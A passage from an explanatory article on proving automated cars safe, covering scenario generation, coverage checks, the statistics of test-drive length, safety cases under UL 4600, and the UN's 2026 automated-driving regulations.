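Weighting by danger gives more attention to the rare cases. A common measure of danger, or criticality, is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. The *Vehicles* review concludes that no criticality measure works for all scenarios. Measures based on vehicles' paths also miss scenarios that become dangerous only when a learned component makes a mistake. A car approaching a road sign on a clear road has nothing to collide with, so the scenario looks harmless until the network mistakes the sign for a vehicle and the car brakes.

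Standards bodies increasingly expect developers to combine several of these measures. ISO 34505, which BSI, the British standards body, published in June 2025, addresses frequency, criticality and complexity, as well as coverage of requirements and of the operational domain.

### Scenarios that machines generate

Recorded traffic contains few dangerous moments, so developers also generate scenarios by computer. *Can AI Generate more Comprehensive Test Scenarios?* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 31 primary studies and ten earlier surveys of such methods. *From Real-World Traffic Data* (2025) describes one method, which creates synthetic critical highway scenarios by sampling from recorded ones and is meant to find unknown unsafe scenarios. This method can produce a car cutting in more closely than any in the recordings, but it is less likely to produce a kind of event that the recordings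 don't contain.

Language models might help because their training text describes many situations that no test car has encountered. In October 2026, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (the same Alexander who had proposed the 100% requirement) reported an experiment in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*. A simulated robot had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room without hitting obstacles. One language model proposed layouts and a second criticised them. If the robot did badly, the system requested similar layouts; otherwise, it requested different ones. The researchers compared 512 of these layouts with two sets of 512 random ones and ran each layout 50 times.

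The robot failed more often and hit more obstacles in the language models' layouts than in the random ones, but the models' layouts covered the room less evenly. The models tended to place obstacles along eight compass directions and usually chose the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles. Some of the extra failures may therefore come from crowding the room rather than from finding an unusual weakness. Two of the three worst layouts were also variations on a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point.

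The researchers recommend random generation for breadth and language models for difficult cases. They acknowledge that their framework has no absolute coverage metric, since its purpose is to find scenarios that nobody knows about. The experiment involved fixed obstacles and no cars, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would work in traffic.

### A feature that nobody listed

All these percentages depend on how somebody chose to describe the scenarios. If the description doesn't include the colour of a pedestrian's coat, a set of tests with no dark coats can still score 100%. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a systematic review, notes that when methods group similar scenarios automatically, their coverage depends on whether the predefined list of features is complete.

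The Japanese association's own checks show how much the description matters. It compared its catalogue of traffic scenarios with crash records from three countries.

| Crash records | What the association counted | Share that fits the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2018–2019 | About a million scenes from crashes between vehicles | 99.89% |
| Germany | 7,567 crashes on controlled-access highways | About 90% |
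| United States | 16 types of highway crash | 6 of 16 |

The three results aren't directly comparable, since the American one counts types of crash regardless of how common they are. The Japanese figure is less impressive than it looks, because almost any crash between two vehicles fits somewhere in the catalogue. The catalogue sorts crashes by whether each vehicle was going straight, changing lane or turning, and by the direction the other vehicle came from. A scene counts as uncovered only if the records list the other vehicle's behaviour as "other".

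The German result is more informative. Forty-nine crashes involved road features that the catalogue lacked because it was based on Japanese road-building rules. Another 731 involved illegal driving, animals, obstacles and similar causes outside the association's method. This suggests that one answer to the objection is to check the list against data that wasn't used to write it. An event that doesn't fit the list can then reveal a feature that nobody included. The check works only if the data record that feature, though, and drone recordings of vehicle paths contain no information about coats. A low score is also more useful than a high one, because it points to something specific that the team has missed.

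The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association instead derives the list of scenarios from physics rather than past events. A camera works with visible light, so engineers can work out that too much light will saturate it and too little contrast will hide objects, without waiting for a low sun to cause an accident. This is probably the best available method for sensors. It helps less with a trained classifier, whose mistakes may come from accidental patterns in its training data that no physical principle predicts.

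Researchers have also tried to improve the vocabulary itself. *Enhancing Scenario-based Testing for Automated Driving Systems* uses numerical measures to compare its own vocabulary with two from industry. This comparison can reveal a term that one vocabulary has and another lacks, but not a feature missing from all three. Neuron coverage, another measure in the *Vehicles* review, is the share of a network's units that the tests activate, so it doesn't require a description of the road. But tests could activate every unit without including a low sun, because the units that respond to a low sun also respond to ordinary pictures.

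ISO 34503 states that the definition of a car's operational design domain (ODD) "will not be exhaustive enough" to cover every condition where the car will drive. ISO's remedy is a fallback manoeuvre when the car leaves its ODD. But a car is unlikely to detect a change in a condition its designers never thought to monitor.

Statistical testing in ordinary traffic doesn't depend on a list of scenarios. On representative roads, a test car will meet pedestrians in dark coats about as often as customers' cars will, even if no one thought to list that scenario.

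## How much testing shows that the remaining risk is acceptable?

Under ISO 21448, the developer sets an acceptance criterion and then a validation target for testing whether it is met. If the criterion is numerical, the developer can calculate the target from it, but the criterion is a judgement about what society will tolerate.

### Setting the limit

ISO (2022) gives a rate of one accident per X kilometres, taken from traffic statistics, as an example of an acceptance criterion. In another example, which uses no accident rate, developers can compare the sideways push from an unwanted lane-keeping intervention with that from a gust of wind, which drivers already cope with.

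The goal behind every criterion is the absence of unreasonable risk, but that goal doesn't specify a numerical limit. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), car makers usually check each hazard separately and consider the car safe if no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require adding up the risks, so a car with 100 small hazards could pass every check and still be dangerous overall. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding them up.

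Another principle is to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. The developer keeps reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost far too much for its benefit. A car that already has few crashes may still need an extra sensor if the sensor is cheap and would prevent some of the remaining crashes.

A third approach compares the car with human drivers. An automated car has a positive risk balance if it causes no more harm than human drivers would, and ideally less. In 2017 a German government ethics commission concluded that licensing automated cars was justifiable only if they could be expected to reduce harm compared with human driving. The German car industry adopted positive risk balance as its main measure, and a joint industry guide published by BMW Group summarises test methods for showing that a car meets it.

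The comparison depends heavily on which human drivers it includes. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a new automated car that drives on empty city streets in good weather. The average human-driven car is about 12 years old, has fewer safety features and is also driven in snow, on dark country roads and sometimes by a drunk driver. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

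### Why a net reduction in harm may not be enough

Koopman, a safety engineer, and Widen, a law professor, accept that automated cars should cause less harm than human drivers, but argue that this isn't enough. One reason is that total harm can fall while risk shifts from one group to another. In one of their hypothetical cases, total road deaths fall by half while pedestrian deaths double. If there were 100 deaths before, 15 of them pedestrians, there would now be 50 deaths, 30 of them pedestrians. People in cars would be much safer, but pedestrians, who may never have agreed to the exchange, would be in more danger.

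Another reason is negligence. If a driver with a perfect 40-year record runs a red light and kills someone, courts don't excuse the driver because of that record. Koopman and Widen want the same standard for computer drivers, so a car that reduces deaths overall still shouldn't roll through stop signs.

They also describe a "risk subsidy". Suppose a manufacturer equips a car with automatic emergency braking and a computer driver that is worse than a human driving the same car. The car may still be safer than the average car, because many older cars lack automatic braking. The braking system then makes the computer driver look safer than it is.

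Kalra and Groves made the opposing case in 2017. As Koopman and Widen summarise it, even a 10% improvement over human drivers is a reason to deploy, because people keep dying while developers wait for something better. The United States had 32,719 road deaths in 2013, so a 10% reduction across all driving would save about 3,300 lives a year. Judging safety by total deaths also makes it harder to block a life-saving technology by pointing to one bad crash. Koopman and Widen concede that a rule against transferring risk could limit how many lives the technology saves.

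Both sides want fewer deaths, but they disagree about whether benefits to some people can make up for extra harm to others. The arithmetic of testing can't settle that disagreement, but it is relevant to Koopman and Widen's other objection, that nobody can accurately measure the reduction in deaths when the cars first go into service.

### How far to drive without an event

Let λ be the highest acceptable rate of a dangerous event, such as one per million kilometres. The usual calculation assumes that these events happen independently and at a constant average rate. A car whose rate is exactly λ then has a probability of e^(−λT) of driving a distance T without one, where e is about 2.718.

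The developer wants this chance to be small, so that an unacceptable car is unlikely to pass by luck. If the required confidence is C, the chance must be no more than 1 − C. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 1 − C and solving for T gives:

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

For 95% confidence, the car has to drive about 3/λ without an event, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. If the limit λ is one event per million kilometres, that is three million kilometres. A car exactly at the limit would average three events over that distance and have only a 5% chance of having none.

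*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies this reasoning to road deaths. There were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, an automated car would have to drive 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

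The choice of confidence level makes a large difference.

| Confidence | Distance without an event | Miles without a death at the 2013 US rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7/λ | 64 million |
| 63% | 1.0/λ | 91 million |
| 95% | 3.0/λ | 275 million |
| 99% | 4.6/λ | 422 million |

Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses a 50% confidence level for individual components. ISO 21448 doesn't require any particular level. Betschinske and colleagues put the confidence level in the standard's worked example at 67% and calculate that 99% would take 4.6 times the distance, but that factor is correct for a starting level of 63%.

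A car that is safe enough can also fail this test. If its true death rate is half the human rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. The developer could plan to allow one death, but the test would then need about 435 million miles for the same confidence. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distance needed to estimate a car's death rate to within 20%, and the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement over human drivers.

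| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for humans, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than for humans | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the developer accepts a 50% chance of detecting the reduction in deaths, the required distance falls from 11 billion miles to about 5 billion. Smaller improvements are much harder to detect, and Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles for a car that is 5% better than human drivers.

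The human benchmark also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer. As a result, the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show that it meets the benchmark rose from about 173 million miles to 275 million. A small test fleet could not cover these distances, but a commercial service could. For example, 2,500 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would cover 275 million miles in a little over two years. During that time, the public would be exposed to the risk that the test is supposed to measure.

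### Counting dangerous behaviour instead of harm

Harm is rare partly because dangerous behaviour, such as braking for a misread road sign, usually doesn't hurt anyone. Annex C of ISO 21448 uses this to shorten the test. Putze and colleagues reproduce its formula, which in words is:

acceptable rate of harm = acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour × chance of exposure × chance that nobody can control the situation × chance of severe harm

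Suppose society accepts one serious injury per 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. Another car is close enough behind in 5% of false brakings, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those cases, and 1% of the collisions cause serious injury. Multiplying these gives a 0.00005 chance that a false braking causes serious injury. Dividing 10⁻⁸ by this figure gives an acceptable rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ false brakings per hour, or one every 5,000 hours.

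The team can now count false brakings instead of injuries. For 95% confidence, it needs about 15,000 hours of driving without a false braking, compared with 300 million hours without a serious injury. A fleet of 100 cars driving continuously could finish the shorter test in about six days, but would need more than 340 years for the longer one. The shorter test still covers unknown unsafe scenarios because the team counts every false braking.

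The reduction in testing depends entirely on the three chances, and Putze and colleagues find three problems with how the annex handles them. First, the formula makes the chance of severe harm depend only on whether anyone can control the situation, but severity also depends on what the car did. A full emergency stop at 130 km/h is likely to cause a worse collision than a brief touch of the brakes.

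The formula also covers only one kind of hazardous behaviour, but several kinds can cause the same injury, so their risks have to be added together. For example, if a truck ahead drops a sheet of ice, the people in an automated car could be hurt because the car was following too closely or because it swerved badly. If four kinds of behaviour share the limit equally and have the same three chances, each may occur at most once every 20,000 hours, and the test grows from 15,000 hours to 60,000.

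Finally, the annex assumes that the chances are known from field data, but they can depend on the automated car. A car that operates only in traffic jams almost always has another vehicle close behind. If the chance of exposure is 50% instead of 5%, the test has to be ten times as long. Data from human drivers won't show this, because the automated car's design and routes determine which situations it gets into. Betschinske and colleagues add that the formula doesn't account for uncertainty in the three chances. An injury rate based on a handful of collisions could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would make the required test length wrong by the same factor.

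The annex also describes ways to split the hazardous behaviour itself into parts. A car can fail to detect an obstacle only if there is one, so the team can measure separately how often obstacles appear and how often the detector misses them. If each estimate has 97.5% confidence, the combined result has at least 95% confidence. Redundancy can reduce the testing effort further. If two detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both would miss the same obstacle once in a million. Two cameras facing the same low sun would probably fail together, so their combined miss rate would be higher.

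### Estimating what the test hasn't found

A test drive can also provide evidence about kinds of trouble that haven't appeared yet. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once for this.

Suppose a car has 40 dangerous events in a million kilometres, and engineers sort them by cause. Twelve of the causes appear only once. The chance that the next event has a new cause is then about 12 ÷ 40, or 0.3. This is because 12 of the 40 events had a cause that would have been new to someone who had seen the other 39.

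With 40 events per million kilometres and a 30% chance that each has a new cause, the car should have about 12 events per million kilometres from causes nobody has seen. If the engineers fixed every known cause without introducing new problems, they could expect the total to drop from 40 to about 12.

This partly answers the objection that nobody can observe the size of Area 3, the unknown unsafe scenarios in ISO 21448. The estimate indicates how often the car will run into these scenarios but not how many exist, and the frequency matters more for risk. But with only 12 single events, chance could easily have produced 8 or 16 instead. The result also depends on how finely the engineers sort the causes, because splitting "low sun" into "low sun on a dry road" and "low sun on a wet road" can create more types that appear once. The estimate also covers only the traffic in which the car drove,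 and it counts a minor event the same as a deadly one.

*Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) distinguishes chance and incomplete knowledge from complete ignorance, and argues that complete ignorance can never be fully disregarded in open traffic. Good–Turing estimation can quantify some of that ignorance, but only for events that engineers would recognise as dangerous if they occurred.

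### The heavy tail

Koopman argued in 2018 that finding and fixing problems one at a time may stop improving safety long before the car is safe enough. Koopman and Widen repeat the argument, on the grounds that the hazards a car meets may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, with a very large number of hazards that are each extremely rare.

Consider two cars that each have one dangerous event per million kilometres. Car A has ten triggering conditions, and each occurs once every ten million kilometres. Car B has 100,000, and each occurs once every 100 billion kilometres. Over ten million kilometres, each car will have about ten events, so the totals will look the same.

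The cars differ in how much risk engineers remove by fixing what the test reveals. For car A, the test should reveal about 63% of the triggering conditions, and fixing them removes 63% of the risk. For car B, it reveals about ten out of 100,000, and fixing those removes 0.01% of the risk. Engineers could repeat the test and fixes for years and hardly improve car B. They can get some warning of this from Good–Turing, because nearly all of car B's events would have a cause that appeared only once, compared with a little over a third of car A's.

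The statistical test is still valid when the tail is heavy. Ten events would show that car B is too dangerous if the limit is one event per ten million kilometres. But a heavy tail makes that failure much harder to repair, because the developer needs a change that works against thousands of different causes at once, such as making the car drive more slowly when its sensors disagree. ISO 21448 allows for gradual improvement but, as Koopman and Widen point out, still presumes that the risk is reasonable when the car is first released. Measurements are needed to establish how heavy the tail is for a given car, and their argument doesn't include them.

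### Failed tests and earlier knowledge

If a dangerous event occurs during a test that allows none, the car has failed. Extending the drive and allowing one event over the longer distance makes a bad car more likely to pass. If a team first drives 3.0/λ and, after a single event, extends the drive to 4.74/λ, a car exactly at the limit passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore require a new test after a failure, with changes to the car if the event was potentially severe.

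ISO's formula for test length comes from Bev Littlewood and David Wright's 1997 paper *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software*, which also examines what to do after a failure. They showed that fixing the problem, ignoring all earlier driving and repeating the original test isn't always the cautious choice, because the failure is evidence that the software may be worse than expected, and starting afresh discards that evidence.

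Their alternative is Bayesian. The assessor starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate is before testing, and updates it as evidence comes in. Suppose the assessor initially treats all rates as equally plausible and conservatively assumes that the repair achieved nothing. One failure then raises the total distance required for 95% confidence from 3.0/λ to 4.74/λ. If the failure happened after 0.5/λ, the car must drive another 4.24/λ, which is more than a fresh test would require. If it happened after 2.9/λ, another 1.84/λ is enough.

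With no failures, this prior gives exactly the same test length as the ordinary formula. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative, gives more weight to very low rates and cuts the required distance from 3.0/λ to about 1.9/λ. In the RAND case, that would reduce the requirement from 275 million miles to about 176 million without any new evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that choosing Bayesian statistics doesn't by itself justify a shorter test. They recommend treating all rates as equally plausible until there is an accepted way to turn knowledge from earlier vehicles into a prior.

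Conservative Bayesian methods, which Littlewood and others developed later, avoid the need for a complete prior. The assessor makes one limited claim, and the method works out the result for the least favourable prior that fits it. For example, the design work and simulations might justify 90% confidence that the true rate is no more than a tenth of the limit. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability lies just above the limit. After driving a distance T without an event, the confidence that the car meets the limit is:

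0.9e^(−0.1λT) / (0.9e^(−0.1λT) + 0.1e^(−λT))

This reaches 95% confidence at about 0.83/λ, or 76 million miles in the RAND case. If the earlier evidence justifies only 50% confidence, the car needs about 3.3/λ, or 300 million miles, which is more than the ordinary formula requires. The method shows how much the conclusion depends on the starting claim, but somebody still has to defend that claim, which is harder for a learned component than for conventional software.

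### What an update does to the evidence

All these calculations assume that the car doesn't change during the test. But manufacturers update their software often, and Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes can shift a system's behaviour significantly. A retrained network that performs better in low sun may perform worse in fog. Koopman and Widen describe adding up miles across software versions as an unsolved problem.

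Suppose a company drives 25 million miles between updates and has no deaths. If it counts only the current version's miles, it can claim with 95% confidence that the death rate is below about 12 per 100 million miles, which is 11 times the rate for human drivers. It could add the miles from the previous ten versions and reach 275 million, but it would then have to assume that none of the updates made the car worse.

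Updates also undermine the assumption that events are independent. Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but thousands of automated cars may run the same software, so a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdraws it. Koopman and Widen add that a power cut or an overloaded mobile network could affect hundreds of cars at once. A long record without such an event provides little evidence about how bad the first one would be.

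A developer can recover some of the lost evidence by running the new software on recordings from earlier cars. Betschinske and colleagues discuss this for emergency braking, where engineers can count how often the new version wrongly predicts a collision and how often that prediction would trigger braking. They caution that the developer must first show that false predictions follow the same pattern in the old recordings as in new driving. The method works better for perception than for driving decisions. If the new version would have braked earlier than the old one, the driver behind would have reacted differently, and the recording doesn't contain that reaction.

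## What must a safety case contain under UL 4600 and the UN's 2026 driving rules?

A safety case is a structured argument that a car is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. It combines evidence from test drives, simulations and design reviews, because each supplies only part of what is needed. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, sets out what the argument must address. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two regulations that also require a safety case.

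### Pedestrians at night

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car stops in time for pedestrians at night". Evidence includes test results, analyses and maintenance records. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones that engineers can check.

A hypothetical robotaxi drives only on lit city streets at up to 50 km/h. At that speed, it travels about 7 metres during its half-second reaction time and 16 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs about 23 metres to stop. The team adds a margin and requires the car to detect pedestrians from at least 35 metres away. The main claim then depends on four smaller ones.

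| Claim | Evidence | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| The network detects at least 99.9% of pedestrians from 35 metres or more | 3,000 recorded night-time approaches without a miss | People who labelled the recordings overlooked some pedestrians |
| The recordings resemble the streets where the car will drive | A comparison of lighting, clothing and ages with a street survey | Hardly anyone in the recordings wore a dark coat |
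| After detecting a pedestrian, the car stops within 23 metres | Track tests on a wet road | Tyres wear down in service |
| Cameras and headlights work as well in service as in the tests | Workshop inspection records | Dirt builds up between inspections |

Under the formula used for whole cars, 3,000 independent approaches without a miss give 95% confidence in the first claim. But the approaches aren't independent if the recordings show the same 30 volunteers 100 times each. And if the volunteers all wore light jackets, the result is weak evidence about people in dark coats.

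With the argument written down, a reviewer could also find a gap in it by reading the table, without running any tests. None of the four claims covers a child who steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, because that child was never visible from 35 metres. The team needs a further claim with its own evidence, perhaps that the car slows down beside parked vehicles.

### Where safety cases come from

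Safety cases grew out of British regulation of dangerous industries. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that the operator of every offshore platform submit a safety case to the regulator, and Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992. Railways and the armed forces also adopted safety cases.

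Regulators require safety cases because they can't write detailed rules for every unusual installation. In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* makes operators responsible for the case because they understand their systems, and it warns against relying on prescriptive rules alone. The same reasoning applies to neural networks, because nobody can write a complete specification for one.

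The regulator still has to understand the safety case, which can fill thousands of pages. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering consultancy that studied automated vehicles for the British government, thought the full documents might be impractical to scrutinise. It proposed giving regulators a safety case report containing only the information they need. This makes the regulator's task manageable, but it also lets the manufacturer choose much of what the regulator sees first.

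### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the handbook on system-theoretic process analysis, set out the best-known objection to safety cases in a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Confirmation bias leads people to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to discount evidence against it, so an engineer whose job is to argue that a car is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. In traditional hazard analysis, the engineer instead looks for ways the car could hurt someone. Leveson also found hardly any evidence, beyond personal experience, that safety cases make systems safer.

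One of the accidents behind this debate happened in 2006, when a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found the safety case full of errors. The people responsible had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that.

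Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended improving safety cases rather than abolishing them. He wanted them to be short, to concentrate on the main risks and to belong to the people who operate the aircraft. Britain created the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in response to his review, with mixed results. MAA audits later found that people still defined and understood safety cases poorly, especially when buying new aircraft. A draft rule in the MAA's *Type Airworthiness Safety Assessment* calls for claims, arguments and evidence, and for independent evaluation of them.

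Another reply is to make doubt part of the argument. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, requires authors to search for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. They must then answer each one or explain why the remaining doubt is tolerable. The right-hand column of the table above lists some defeaters. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* applies the method to automated cars.

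Assurance 2.0 also involves checking whether a piece of evidence would look different if the claim were false. A network that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 has a 74% chance of passing the 3,000 approaches, while one that misses one in 500 has about a 0.25% chance, so the test separates the two well. But if both networks miss only people in dark coats, and the recordings contain no dark coats, both will pass every time and the evidence won't help distinguish a good network from a bad one.

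Defenders can also say that a manufacturer filling in a checklist wants to pass just as much as one writing an argument, and that an explicit argument at least gives a critic something to challenge. That seems right, but an explicit argument helps only if a competent critic has the time and authority to challenge it. These replies describe plausible ways to reduce confirmation bias, but they don't provide the measurements of effectiveness that Leveson found missing.

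### UL 4600 assesses the argument

UL first published UL 4600 in 2020. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who argues that net reductions in harm aren't enough, led the writing of the first draft. The standard lets developers follow ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or their own process when designing a car, and use the resulting documents as evidence. It sets no numerical limit on risk, so developers must choose an acceptance criterion and justify it.

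The standard does prescribe the range of topics. Each clause states what the developer must argue in the safety case, then lists prompts naming hazards, conditions and design questions that a team could easily forget. UL 4600 grades these prompts by how much freedom the developer has to leave them out.

| Grade | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Address the topic in every safety case |
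| Required | Address it unless it can't apply to this vehicle, and explain why if so |
| Highly recommended | Address it or record a reason for leaving it out |
| Recommended | Consider it as optional good practice |

A developer can address a prompt without adding a feature. If a prompt concerns snow, the developer of a robotaxi in Phoenix can argue that the operational design domain (ODD) excludes snow and that the car will stop safely if some falls. The standard also lists pitfalls, which warn about arguments that tend to go wrong. One pitfall would be citing a robotaxi's good record on empty daytime streets as evidence that it is safe on crowded streets at night.

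The lists partly answer Leveson, because they include awkward questions that a team would prefer not to ask itself. They also record what other engineers have learned from earlier failures. But a list can't include a hazard that nobody has thought of, and a team can answer every prompt superficially.

Under UL 4600, a safety case must cover more than driving. A human driver also notices problems such as a burning smell, a loose wheel or a door left open. When a company removes the driver, the safety case has to explain who or what now notices these problems. It must also cover maintenance, software tools, parts from suppliers, communication links and how the car interacts with police and firefighters after a crash.

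### Learned components under UL 4600

The provisions on machine learning first require the developer to argue that the training and test data cover the ODD, that the labels are accurate enough and that the test data are independent of the training data. If pictures from one drive end up in both sets, a network can score well partly by recognising streets and people it has already seen.

Rare cases need their own argument because a good average can hide failures in them. If one pedestrian in 2,000 uses a wheelchair and a network misses half of those pedestrians, the misses lower its average detection rate by 0.025 percentage points. The developer also has to consider how the network responds to objects absent from its training data, and whether small changes in an image can change its output.

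When the developer retrains a network, engineers must also work out which claims in the safety case the change affects and renew the evidence for them. In the robotaxi example, a new pedestrian detector would invalidate the evidence from the 3,000 night-time approaches, but the track tests of the brakes would still count. This lets the team identify which evidence has expired, but it doesn't solve the statistical problem of adding up miles across software versions.

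An independent assessor then examines the argument, the evidence and the answers to the prompts. Self-assessment by the team that built the car isn't enough, but the assessor may work for the same company if the company can show sufficient independence. Conformance therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an outsider has assessed the car. An assessor who finds the argument inadequate can refuse to confirm that it conforms to UL 4600, but the company can still put the car on the road unless a law, an insurer or a customer requires conformance.

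### What happens when the road surprises the developer

UL 4600 allows developers to release cars without knowing every dangerous scenario. In the safety case, they must acknowledge the remaining uncertainty, argue that the risk is acceptable despite it, and explain how they will notice if the argument is wrong.

The main tool is the safety performance indicator (SPI), a measurement with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For the robotaxi, the team could count pedestrians whom the car first detects from less than 35 metres away despite a clear view. The claim allows one such late detection per 1,000 pedestrians. If the fleet passes 20,000 pedestrians in a week of night driving, about 20 late detections would be consistent with the claim. Forty would be strong evidence that the claim is false, even if every car stopped in time and nobody complained.

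An ordinary performance figure, such as crashes per million kilometres, might not change for months. The SPI reveals the problem earlier because it measures the claim directly. It can also reveal that the company was lucky. If cars stop in time only because most pedestrians wait at the kerb, the crash record will look fine even though the safety argument has already failed.

A car can't record a pedestrian it never detects. To measure these misses, engineers would need a second sensor, such as a laser scanner, or a slower and more accurate network that examines recordings afterwards. Both might overlook the same person in a dark coat. UL 4600 therefore also requires the company to investigate incidents and unexpected events that no SPI anticipated. Engineers have to find the cause, correct the safety case and change the car or its ODD if necessary. They might also add a new claim with its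 own SPI.

The European Commission submitted a paper on SPIs to a UN working group in October 2026, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules. The paper distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries, from leading ones, such as near misses. Researchers tested several indicators on SHRP2, a collection of recordings from ordinary American drivers with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. They scored how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832.

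A score of 0.883 means the indicator rates a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving in about 88% of randomly chosen pairs. Normal driving is so much more common than crashing that most alarms could still be false. The recordings also come from people driving, so a threshold that suits human drivers may not suit an automated car that keeps different distances. A measure of distance between vehicles would also miss the failure in the robotaxi example, which is why UL 4600 ties each SPI to a particular claim.

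### Abuse and physical attack

Unlike ISO 21448, UL 4600 covers foreseeable abuse and physical attack on the vehicle. A robotaxi company has to consider passengers who block a door sensor for fun, pedestrians who jump in front of the car because they know it will brake, and people who shine lasers into cameras or stick tape over road signs.

The safety case has to explain why the remaining risk from attacks is acceptable, perhaps because the car stops gently when a camera is blinded. The developer doesn't have to make the car withstand every attack, but can no longer end the analysis by calling the behaviour abuse, which was enough for the lane-keeping system in ISO's 2019 example. UL 4600 also requires a plan for computer security but leaves the technical details to other standards.

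### Two UN regulations for two groups of countries

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes common rules for vehicles, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both apply to automated driving systems that perform the whole driving task. Their content is much the same, but they enter national law in different ways.

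Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which an authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale and other member countries recognise the approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement, whose members include countries without such approvals, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

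Press reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that they were expected to start in roughly a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. For Regulation No. 185, the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) supports January. The notice, dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, after which the regulation enters into force unless more than a fifth of them have objected. It won't apply in countries that object or that announce they don't intend to apply it from the start.

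The forum's vote established the Global Technical Regulation, but that alone changes no national law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each member then starts its own process for adopting all or part of the text. A member that can't adopt it notifies the forum and gives the reason. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin considers American adoption very unlikely but expects the text to influence what American regulators accept as credible evidence. In July, NHTSA began collecting comments for new voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases.

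Other countries are moving towards binding rules. China's representative described a national regulation that builds on the draft and adds more detail, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). In *UN automated driving regulation*, Gardner (2026) expects the British government to use the UN rules for technical approval and its own Automated Vehicles Act 2024 for licensing and supervision. The EU has regulated fully automated vehicles since 2022 under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

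### What the manufacturer has to provide

The UN rules put less weight on fixed tests than most vehicle regulations do. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the rules relied more on the manufacturer's management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. Sidley describes the early 2026 draft in detail. The drafters later changed provisions on data recording and on what the car does when it can't continue, but the adopted rules, as Gardner summarises them, keep the same main elements.

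The safety management system is a company's processes for finding and controlling risks, from development through production to daily operation. It should specify, for example, who is told when a test car fails to detect a pedestrian, and who can stop a release. Independent auditors from inside and outside the company must check the system periodically. UL 4600 is mostly about the argument for one product, whereas the management system concerns the organisation that produces the arguments.

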